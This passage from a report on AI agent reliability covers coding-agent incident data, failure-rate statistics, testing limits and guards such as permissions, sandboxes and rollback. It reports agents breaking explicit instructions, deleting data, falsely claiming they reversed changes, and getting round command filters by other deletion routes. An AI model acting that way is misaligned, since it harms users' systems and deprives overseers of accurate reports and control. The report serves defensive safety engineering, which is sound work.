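The researchers label the unsupported claims "deception", but they use the word to describe what the agent wrote, without inferring intent. They graded 150 failures as critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm, and 176 as high, meaning severe harm that was recoverable with a lot of manual work. Together these make up 60% of the total. About three in ten of the reports involved data loss.

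One developer told an agent to add new code to a live web service without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. The agent then falsely reported that it had reversed the change. It also added a software library without checking that the service could run it, and the resulting crash forced an emergency rollback. As in the Replit case, the agent broke an explicit instruction and gave its user false information about the state of the system.

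A developer asked an agent to set up a cloud database for a 35-megabyte dataset. The agent chose one that cost $375 a month and gave no warning about the price. The developer didn't discover the problem for six months and received a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost around $30. Because the agent had completed the task, a measure of task success would not have detected the problem.

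Al Hasan and Biswas also tried to separate failures of the model from failures of the software around it, which is the question Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about. In a sample of 15 reports, they attributed nine failures to the model and six to the surrounding software. They call the result preliminary because public reports seldom include a full record of what the agent did.

### Why incident counts give no failure rate

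Of the 16,586 complaints about coding agents that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, 547 (3.3%) described a confirmed safety failure. This percentage is not the rate at which agents fail dangerously, which Al Hasan and Biswas state cannot be calculated from their data. Calculating that rate requires the total number of tasks or actions the agents carried out, including those that went well and that nobody had reason to write about.

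The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = N × p × r

N is the number of tasks, p is the probability that a task ends in a safety failure, and r is the probability that a failure leads to a report that the researchers find and confirm. If r were 1, the 547 failures would imply a p of about one in 1,800 for a million tasks, or one in 1.8 million for a billion tasks. But r is below 1, because many people never report a failure and companies often deal with theirs privately, so the true rates would be higher by an unknown factor.

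The same problem affects comparisons within the data. Fixing bugs and setting up or configuring software accounted for over 65% of the reported failures. The researchers conclude from such figures that serious failures become more likely as an agent has more freedom to change things. That is plausible, since an agent that can only read files can't delete them. But if these tasks made up the same share of what people asked agents to do, they would be no more failure-prone than the rest. In their discussion of limitations, Al Hasan and Biswas themselves caution against treating the figures as comparative risks.

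Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. The monthly number of failure labels roughly doubled from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July, then reached 182 in August. Agents may have become more dangerous, more people may have started using them, or users may have become more willing to complain. Reports also tend to concern the most popular tools, so a product with many complaints might have a lower failure rate than one that few people use.

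An operator can measure how often its own agent fails, but the rate depends on which actions it counts. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, of which 9,700 only read data and 300 make changes, and one of those changes deletes the wrong file. The failure rate is one in 10,000 per call but one in 300 per change. The per-change rate is more useful for deciding whether to give the agent write access, though the per-call rate makes the agent look safer.

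The reports are still useful for hazard analysis, because one genuine case proves that a failure can happen. After PocketOS, an engineer has good reason to ask whether an agent could find a powerful token in an unrelated file, and can answer that without knowing the failure rate.

### Measuring reliability

In a test, researchers know how many tasks the agent attempted. Rabanser and colleagues derived four dimensions of reliability from practice in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and process control, then defined twelve measures for AI agents.

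| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | Ran each task five times |
| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when conditions change | Reworded requests, changed data formats and made tools fail |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Asked the agent to rate its confidence after each task |
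| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Had a language model judge the record of each task |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The general-assistant tasks come from the GAIA benchmark and require browsing the web and working with files. The customer-service tasks come from τ-bench, in which the agent deals with simulated airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

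The formula for outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², comes from the variance of a result that is either success or failure. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, the variance is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

If an agent asked to refund a cancelled flight succeeds in three runs out of five, p is 0.6 and the score is (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04, although it succeeded more often than not. Five runs give only a rough estimate of p. An agent with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but it can't succeed in exactly half of five runs, so it would score 0.2 on average. The published scores, which average over all the tasks, may therefore be slightly too high for inconsistent agents.

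Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action from one run to the next, but in a different order. This is harmless for some tasks, but an agent that sometimes tries to copy a database after deleting it is dangerous even if its list of actions never changes. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can find more ways to solve a problem.

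The predictability results differ for calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and it discriminates well if it is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all. Its confidence would not help an engineer who has time to check only one action in five choose which ones to check. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones. Their discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on the general-assistant tasks, where some of the latest models did worse.

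Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the general-assistant tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the more structured airline tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, although differences between the benchmarks could also explain the gap.

Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability may come from how the researchers define consistency. A model that never solves a difficult task has a consistency of 1. If its successor solves the task half the time, accuracy rises from 0 to 50% and consistency falls to 0. The successor is more capable, and a person who can check its answers would prefer it. But an operator may have good reason to prefer the older model for unsupervised work, because people know not to give it that task. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar point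 about an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. They write that it may be a useful assistant "yet an unacceptable autonomous system".

Their overall score averages the first three dimensions and leaves out safety. The safety score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Suppose one agent commits four low-severity violations in 100 tasks, and another commits a single high-severity one, such as exposing customers' data. Both score 0.99:

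1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99

If safety were part of the average, a 0.01 rise in consistency would cancel out the second agent's violation. The researchers therefore treat safety as a separate constraint, so that no gain elsewhere can offset a decline in it. Recent models broke the airline's rules less often than older models did, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

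Neither benchmark involves production infrastructure, and the researchers tested only one software set-up for each. They also acknowledge that a language model acting as judge can make mistakes. The rate at which agents broke an airline's refund rules is not an estimate of how often they would delete databases.

### Consistency on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) presents a newer test of how reliably models handle simple questions. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers tested 18 models in three ways: on a single try, with credit for at least one success in four tries, and with credit only for succeeding every time.

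An agent's chance of succeeding at least once in several tries can be much higher than its chance of succeeding every time. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent try, it succeeds at least once in four tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴ and all four times with probability p⁴. For p = 0.9, these probabilities are 99.99% and 65.6%.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. With four tries they reached 100%. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the average fell to 85.8%. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a model from one of Google's competitors had the highest score on this stricter measure, 92.4%. Weaker models lost far more. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged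 from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Which measure matters to an operator depends on what happens after a wrong answer. Success in one try out of four may be enough if the agent drafts a configuration file and an automatic test rejects the bad drafts. It isn't enough if the agent issues commands directly to a live database, because the agent can't take back the three failed tries.

The scores don't measure how often models fail at simple requests in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This left out the many easy questions that all five answered correctly every time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so an agent that reads text logs may do better than the scores suggest, while errors are a greater concern for one that reads graphs from screenshots. The exam also used only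 single questions without tools, so it doesn't measure how errors build up over a long task.

The newest models have also been tested on longer work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong assessed the quality of the work but not whether a model would produce the same quality again. An operator who wants to know how either model would handle the same outage five times would have to test that on a copy of their own system.

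## How much testing can prove about a rare failure

An operator can run an AI agent through simulated outages on a copy of its own system and count the failures. A count of zero limits how high the failure rate is likely to be, but it doesn't mean that the agent never fails, because a short series of tests can easily miss a rare failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose a component fails with probability p each time someone calls on it. Suppose also that the tests are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the next, and representative, meaning that the tester draws them from the same mix of demands as live use. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out which values of p would make a clean record surprising, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

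(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A component with a failure probability above 3/n would fail at least once in more than 95% of such test series. After a series with no failures, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that p is below 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which recommends the rule to surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley.

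By this rule, the hospital's 500 simulated incidents without a violation show only that its agent leaves too few servers running in less than about 1 in 167 incidents. Stronger claims need proportionally more tests:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Needed with no failures | Needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 tests | 4,700 tests |
| Below 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 tests | 47,400 tests |
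| Below 1 in a billion hours | 342,000 years | 541,000 years |

SIL 4, the strictest level of IEC 61508, begins at one failure in 10,000 demands. To show that rate with 95% confidence, a system must handle about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is 3 divided by the failure rate. An agent that restarts servers 2,000 times a month would take 15 months to meet that many real demands. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which is why the standard's annex lists 4.6 billion hours for a rate of one failure per billion hours.

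The last column comes from setting the chance of at most one failure to 5%, which replaces the 3 with about 4.74. It applies only if the tester planned a series of that length and left the component unchanged. A tester who plans 30,000 tests, sees a failure and then decides to carry on gets a second chance to pass, and so needs somewhat more tests than the column gives. If engineers repair the component, assessors of nuclear protection systems usually treat it as new and restart the count at zero.

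The 95% means that a component that misses the target would pass the test no more than one time in twenty. It isn't the probability that this component meets the target, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

### Claims that testing cannot reach

According to Rushby's *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009), testing can in practice show a failure rate no lower than about 1 in 10,000. Aviation sets a far lower ceiling, one in a billion flight hours, for each failure that could destroy an aircraft, because there are many such failures.

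In the 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait for a life-critical system to fail for the first time. They assumed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, or one in ten billion per hour. With one copy on test, the expected wait is 1.14 million years. With ten copies, which they considered the most that developers can usually afford, it is 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it is 114 years. A single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

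They also examined two ways around the problem. The first is a reliability growth model, in which engineers track how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then extrapolate. In one program from an earlier experiment, each repair cut the failure rate to roughly a quarter of its previous value. On that trend, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before and so takes longer to find. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

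The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, which vote on each output. If three versions each fail independently once in a million executions, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Without independence, nobody can calculate that figure from the versions' own failure rates. Testers would have to measure how often versions fail together, and that rate must be as low as the one they set out to prove. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal it. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Rushby writes that engineers have largely abandoned the idea. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in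 which AI agents built on the same model also tended to fail together, so an operator can't multiply the agents' failure rates to find how often they will fail together.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, after considering more kinds of evidence. They calculated how much failure-free operation is needed to support a given reliability claim at a given level of confidence, and also examined evidence from reliability growth models, redundancy and good engineering practice. Combining all of these supports a stronger claim than any one alone, but they found that it could still fall several orders of magnitude short of what some applications required.

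*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) looked back after 20 years and found the basic message still valid, though some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor had needed a failure probability of 1 in 10 million demands, while the figure for a newly proposed reactor was 1 in a billion. Other writers often cite the earlier work for a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, but the 2011 paper explained that it had set none, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it.

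When nobody can demonstrate that a system meets the required failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini see three options, which are using it with limited confidence, not using it, or relaxing the requirement. They regard relaxing the requirement as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which people should make openly instead of overstating the technical evidence. An operator whose evidence supports a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for an AI agent would have to defend that rate to the customers who bear the risk.

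### Adding what people knew before the test

Assessors usually know something about a component before they test it, such as how carefully engineers built it or how similar ones have performed. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge, expressed as a prior, with the test results. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people can justify so much detail.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method uses the lowest confidence given by any prior consistent with that statement.

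Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use the example of an assessor who is 75% confident that a component fails on no more than 1 in 100,000 demands, and who has to show that it fails on no more than 1 in 10,000. In the least favourable case, the component fails at exactly 1 in 100,000 if it is good and at just over 1 in 10,000 if it is not, because those two are the hardest to tell apart. After n tests without failure, the assessor's confidence is at least

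0.75(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ / [0.75(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.25(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ]

Confidence reaches 95% after about 20,500 tests. An assessor who was only 50% confident at the start would need about 32,700. Good prior evidence therefore reduces the number of tests needed, but a few hundred tests still don't prove a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

An operator may care less about the failure rate than about getting through the next month without a failure. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out the lowest probability that a component will handle a given number of future demands, based on its past successes and failures. The prior that gives the most pessimistic answer to this question differs from the one that gives the most pessimistic limit on the failure rate. An assessor therefore can't assume that a calculation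 that is cautious for one claim is also cautious for another.

### When more successes lower confidence

These calculations all assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao show how much the conclusions depend on that assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If this is higher than the ordinary failure probability, passes and failures come in runs. In the extreme case, a component either passes every test or fails every test. A component with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand would then have a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether the tester ran ten tests or ten million.

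Such runs of success can occur because the test cases are all easy or because the oracle (whatever decides whether an output is correct) overlooks failures. Suppose the assessor in the example allows a 1% chance that the results are positively correlated. The method then assumes that, if they are, the correlation is perfect and the component slightly misses the target.

| Tests without failure | Confidence if tests are independent | Confidence with a 1% doubt |
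|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 20,500 | 95% | 94% |
| 55,000 | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| 200,000 | Over 99.99% | 91% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.99% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 0.3% |

With the 1% doubt, confidence peaks at around 55,000 tests and then falls. A good component that fails once in 100,000 demands has less than a 1% chance of passing 500,000 tests in a row, so after that many passes, a fault in the tests is a more likely explanation than a good component. In an example published by Salako and Zhao, a component had passed 100,000 tests. If the tests were independent, the assessor could be 99% confident that the failure probability was below about 1 in 21,000. A 0.35% doubt about independence raised that bound to 1 in 10, roughly 2,000 times higher.

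These are worst cases, and they don't mean that a long record without failures should usually lower confidence. In the companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), the cautious and ordinary calculations nearly agree at first and diverge only as successes accumulate. The fall in confidence also depends on assuming that even a good component sometimes fails. For a reactor protection system simple enough to be free of faults, confidence levels off instead. Salako and Zhao don't think anyone can expect automated driving software, which relies on machine learning, to be free of faults, and an agent built on a language model is no more likely to be.

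A few failures can help, because they prove that the tests can detect a failure. Confidence can then rise towards certainty, but only after many more successful tests. Planting known errors among the test results and checking that the oracle detects them gives some of the same reassurance with less effort.

Missing detail in the records can also make evidence look too good. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* considers a monitor that can overrule an automated car's planned manoeuvre, and that can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. If the monitor has never failed, it doesn't matter whether the log distinguishes the two types of failure. After one failure, however, an assessor who knows which type occurred may need about 1,000 times more failure-free operation to regain 95% confidence than one who knows only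 that something failed. If the assessor had no grounds for ruling out that one type was practically impossible, no amount of failure-free operation is enough to regain that confidence. An assessor using the less detailed log can therefore be too optimistic even with a cautious method. An operator's log should at least distinguish restarts that an agent should not have made from those it should have made but didn't.

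### Testing an AI agent

The rule of three assumes representative tests, and few tests of AI agents are even roughly representative. Test tasks tend to involve one clear problem, while in a live outage the alarms may contradict each other and another engineer may be halfway through a change.

The conditions that a test set leaves out may cause most of the failures. Suppose an agent mishandles 1 in 100,000 routine incidents but 1 in 10 incidents that happen during a partial network failure, and that 0.5% of incidents are of the second kind. Its overall failure rate is

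0.995 × 0.00001 + 0.005 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00051

or about 1 in 2,000, and 98% of the failures happen during network trouble. If the testers used only routine incidents, the agent would have a 74% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure. They would then claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, five times better than the true one.

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) estimate a separate failure rate for each situation, such as rain at night for a car's camera, and weight each rate by how often the situation occurs. They designed the method for machine-learning components, because a single pooled rate can hide situations in which a component performs badly or testers have little data.

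Testing situations separately also takes fewer tests. If an improved agent passes all 300 tests during simulated network failures, its failure rate there is probably below 1 in 100. If network failures affect 0.5% of incidents, those incidents would then add at most 0.005 × 0.01, or 1 in 20,000, to the overall failure rate. Random testing would need 60,000 clean runs to support the same limit. However, the saving depends on knowing how common network failures are. If they affect 5% of incidents, the limit rises to 1 in 2,000.

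Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing for rare conditions. Testers can run more tasks, corrupt the inputs, break tools, or change data formats. For an agent, the tests would include corrupted memory and web pages with hidden instructions. These tests show how an agent fails and whether its operator can detect and contain the damage. Because testers chose the conditions for their difficulty, the raw failure count is not an estimate of the failure rate in live use.

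Repeating a task is a poor substitute for testing a new one. A team that runs 300 tasks 100 times each has 30,000 results. If each result depended only on the task, the team would have just 300 independent tests, enough to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100. If results varied as much between repeats as between tasks, the team could claim 1 in 10,000. Agents' results do vary between repeats, so the rate the team can claim is somewhere in between. When agents keep a memory between tasks, their results also depend on earlier runs, because one bad entry can spoil many later ones.

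Correlation also affects records from live use. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 cases from 2017 to 2019 in which automated cars being tested in California left autonomous mode. For Waymo, one of the four companies, the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. Once the analysis accounted for this extra variation, an apparent downward trend in Waymo's rate could no longer be distinguished from chance.

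Most large test series need an automated grader, often another language model. If the grader misses a share m of all failures, a clean series of n tests supports only

p < 3 / [n(1 − m)]

A grader that misses half of the failures at random doubles the number of tests needed, from 30,000 to 60,000. If a grader always misses one kind of failure, such as a backup that the agent silently disabled, no number of tests will reveal it. Testers can apply the rule of three to the grader too. If it catches all of 300 known failures, it probably misses fewer than 1 in 100 failures like them. False alarms matter less for safety, but people have to spend time checking them. A grader that wrongly rejects 1 in 1,000 good runs would produce about 30 false alarms in 30,000 tests.

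Some results are hard even for people to grade. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* points out that a safe outcome after a car brakes doesn't show that the car needed to brake. Similarly, a server that is healthy five minutes after an agent restarts it might have recovered anyway. To find out, the tester would have to replay the incident without the restart.

### Why evidence lapses after a change

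A test result applies only to the whole configuration that was tested. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it and takes the wrong action, even though no single component appears to have failed. Testing the model alone would not have revealed the problem. They conclude that a team must record every change to the model, prompt, policy, tools, skills or workflow, and retest whatever the change affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid.

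If an agent had no permission to delete storage during 30,000 tests, those tests provide almost no evidence about whether it would delete the wrong volume once it had that permission. A new model can change the agent's behaviour on any task, so it is hard to argue that any earlier result still applies. Removing a permission is much safer, though a team should still check how the agent reacts when a command it used to rely on fails.

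Frequent updates limit what a live record can prove, because the count starts again with each new version. Suppose an agent restarts servers 2,000 times a month and the provider replaces its model every two months. Each version handles 4,000 restarts, so even a perfect record supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,300. Staying on one version for longer would allow a stronger claim, but the operator would have to do without the provider's improvements.

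Some of the old evidence may carry over. Salako and Zhao describe conservative methods for cases where assessors have reason to think a new system is no worse than the one it replaces. Engineers who corrected one line of a conventional program might be able to justify that assumption. It is much harder to justify for a retrained language model, since a higher average score doesn't rule out a new weakness.

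An agent can also change without anyone updating it, by saving new instructions to its memory or revising its own settings. Pan and colleagues would treat every change the agent keeps as a new version, to be tested again and monitored. An operator who can't keep up with that testing could stop the agent from keeping changes.

### What cheap simulation can and cannot add

Simulation makes it practical to run many tests. If a simulated outage takes ten minutes, 100 copies of an agent can run 30,000 of them in 50 hours. Butler and Finelli recognised that fast tests help most when real demands are rare. They assumed a tenth of a second per test and the same target as before, one chance in a billion of failing in ten hours. For a system that receives ten inputs a second, the expected testing time before a failure was 1.14 million years. At one input an hour it fell to 32 years, and at one a month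 to 16 days. They warned that systems with rarer inputs usually take longer to process each one, so testing would take longer than these figures suggest, as it certainly would for an agent that needs ten minutes per incident.

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that faster and cheaper computers had made very long test series feasible. Other doubts then matter more than the number of tests, especially whether the test equipment and the oracle (the means of deciding whether each test passed) can be trusted. For instance, a simulator may restart every server cleanly when some real servers would come back with a damaged disk.

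One cautious way to allow for this is to assume that the agent always fails in conditions the simulator leaves out. If those conditions make up a share u of live demands, then after n clean tests

p < u + (1 − u) × 3/n

If u is 1 in 1,000, then 30,000 tests without a failure support an upper limit of about 1 in 900 on the failure rate. Running a hundred times as many tests lowers that limit only to about 1 in 1,000. The operator would gain more by studying past incidents to find out what the simulator omits.

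Another way to find out is to run the agent in shadow mode, where it receives real incidents and records what it would do, but its commands have no effect. Herd and colleagues suggest collecting field evidence this way, since it exposes a component to real conditions without putting anyone at risk. For an agent, however, shadow mode tests little beyond the first command. If the agent proposes a restart, the restart never happens, so nobody learns what the agent would have done if restarting had made the outage worse.

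## Checks, rollback and human approval around the AI

A system can be safer than the AI inside it if its other parts stop the AI's mistakes or repair the damage. The basic relation is

harmful events per year = N × p × m

The expected number of harmful events a year is N × p × m, where N is the number of write actions the AI proposes in a year, p is the probability that a proposed action is harmful, and m is the probability that the guard, the component that checks each action, misses a harmful one. Suppose an agent proposes 24,000 restarts a year and one in 1,000 would do harm. Without a guard, there would be 24 harmful events a year. A guard that misses one harmful action in 20 would cut that to 1.2. To get the same result without a guard, the developers would have to make the agent 20 times less likely to propose a harmful action.

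### Measuring what a guard misses

An operator has to measure m on the harmful actions its own agent proposes. An agent usually goes wrong while working to complete its task, so its harmful commands tend to look like sensible next steps. They may be much harder for a guard to recognise than the examples a tester invents.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that reads the user's messages and the coding agent's commands, and blocks commands that seem dangerous and unauthorised. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 harmful actions that agents had attempted in employees' real sessions. If an agent proposed 24 harmful actions a year, an operator relying on the artificial test would expect 1.4 to get through, while the real cases suggest 4.1. The two sets contain different kinds of harm. With only 52 real cases, the true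 miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It could also be higher for harmful actions that nobody noticed, because the sample excludes them.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" has not approved the agent overwriting the project's history.

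Reducing false alarms can increase misses. The guard's quick initial check missed 6.6% of real harmful actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower check of everything it flagged cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Over 24,000 harmless actions, adding the slower check would reduce needless interruptions from about 2,040 to 96.

### When two failure rates can be multiplied

Multiplying p by m is valid because m is the miss rate on harmful proposals. The guard's overall failure rate would not work in place of m, because the agent and the guard may tend to fail on the same requests. Suppose 1% of requests are ambiguous, and the agent and the guard each misjudge a tenth of those and no others. Each then fails on one request in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates gives one in a million. But even if their errors on ambiguous requests are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1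 × 0.1 of all requests, or one in 10,000.

Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way round this problem for one kind of design. Their model was the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system, A, has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could claim that it was free of faults. The backup, B, is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might believe that it has no design faults at all. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a demand, and pB the probability that B contains any fault. Then

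P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B has a fault) = pA × pB

The inequality holds because the system can't fail if B is free of faults. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case for a faulty B, in which it fails whenever A does. The multiplication is valid because a fault in B is part of its design, which doesn't depend on the demand. A's failure shows that the demand was difficult, but gives no information about whether B has a fault.

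The assessor's estimates of pA and pB can still be wrong together, mainly because both designs may rest on the same mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby put this doubt into a separate term, C:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

They consider 1 in 100,000 realistic for C and 1 in 1,000 for each of the others, which gives about 1.1 in 100,000. Nearly all of that comes from C, so improving either channel would hardly help. The engineers would do better to check the requirements again.

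For an AI agent, B could be a short program that refuses any restart that would leave fewer than four servers running. Engineers can test such a program thoroughly and perhaps prove it correct. A second language model can't play this role because nobody can plausibly claim that it is free of faults, so its misses have to be measured. If the operator thinks there is a 1% chance that the short program is faulty, the 24 harmful proposals lead to at most 0.24 expected events a year, before allowing for C. That figure averages two possibilities. Most probably the program stops every violation of its rule, but if it has a fault, it could let through all 24.

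A guard can also work exactly as designed and enforce the wrong rule. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A300 that stalled in 1997. A monitor was designed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a failure of the equipment carrying the data. The aircraft really was rolling faster than that, and the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. A guard that blocks restarts could similarly prevent the one restart that would end an outage, so the operator has to count the harm from false alarms too.

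Bloomfield and Rushby suggest guarding simple limits that keep the whole system safe. Nuclear protection systems, for example, limit pressure and temperature without needing a detailed picture of the core. A minimum number of healthy servers is a comparable limit. Bloomfield and Rushby say that relying only on adjustments to the AI model itself is like "the fox guarding the henhouse".

### Permissions, separate roles and fixed rules

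Narrow permissions block an action whatever led the agent to attempt it. An agent cannot delete a database if no credential it can reach allows deletion. This protection fails when a permission is broader than people realise, as with the token at PocketOS and, by Amazon's account, the role at AWS. People also widen permissions to avoid interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules letting some commands run without approval, and that many of these rules allowed almost anything. Even correct permissions do not keep an agent to its task, since an agent allowed to restart servers can restart the wrong one.

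Separating read access from write access limits the harm an agent can do while it investigates. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for cloud operations in which one component plans but can't touch the servers, another can only read from them, and a third can make changes only with permitted commands. The system solved 66.3% of 86 benchmark tasks in at least one of five attempts, against 41.9% for the best earlier system. The separation therefore didn't prevent good performance, but the score doesn't show how many harmful commands it stopped. A wrong diagnosis can still lead to a permitted but harmful repair, and an agent with read-only access can still leak a password.

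Fixed rules give the same answer every time, but many check a command's wording rather than its effect. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 52 of them, a filter on the text of commands had failed for this reason. An agent blocked from using the usual deletion command, "rm", can still delete files in several other ways, including with a Python function. In 77 reports, restrictions covered only the agent's built-in tools, so it could get round them with typed commands. A database service that refuses every deletion, whichever command requests it, avoids this problem, but no fixed rule stops a kind of harm that its writer did not think of.

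### Trial runs and gradual execution

Running a command in a copy of the system shows what it does there before it reaches the original. A guard that reads only the command can't detect harm that depends on the project's settings. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of "make clean && make", a routine command that removes old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another the project's settings make it delete the source code and its history.

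A tool called Caper runs each command in an isolated container and records which files it changed and what connections it attempted. A language model then compares these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes in the container if the model approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state. Of 682 coding tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six other systems and 19.7% with no guard.

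The researchers also wrote 102 tasks that hid the harm inside a program the user had asked the agent to run, and paired each with a harmless twin. Claude Code's automatic check left harm in 62.7% of these harmful tasks, compared with 14.8% of the ordinary ones, and Caper left it in 7.8%. Caper blocked 1% of the harmless twins, while the same model without the report of effects blocked 61.8%. However, the report was useful only to a capable approver. With a weaker model, it greatly reduced false alarms, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

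Rolling back the container can't recall a message that has already left it, so Wu and colleagues disabled the network. A program may also behave differently on the real system than in the container, for instance because it runs at a different time of day. A coding project is fairly easy to copy, but a live cloud service with its traffic and customer data is much harder, and a chemical plant can only be simulated.

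Gradual execution applies canary releases to an agent's actions. The agent changes one server, waits, checks its health and then moves to the next. This limits the blast radius, the part of the system that one wrong action can damage, if the harm appears before the agent moves on. If a faulty setting takes an hour to exhaust a server's memory and the agent changes a server every five minutes, the agent will have changed about 12 servers before the first one fails.

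### Rollback and backups

Rollback can repair damage only if somebody notices it and there is an earlier state to return to. Among the cases of file damage and leaks where Zhong and colleagues could determine the outcome, 31% were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort and 40% were partly or wholly unrecoverable. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. Public reports probably overstate the share of serious losses, since people have little reason to report a file they restored quickly.

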